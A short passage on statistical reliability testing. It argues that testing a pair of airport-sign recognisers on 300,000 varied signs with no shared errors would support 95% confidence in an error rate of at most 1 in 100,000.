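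This claim is modest enough to test, unlike those that Butler and Finelli ruled out. If testers showed the pair 300,000 signs, in a realistic mix of airports, light and weather, and found no shared wrong readings or shared misses, they could be 95% confident that such errors affect no more than 1 sign in 100,000.
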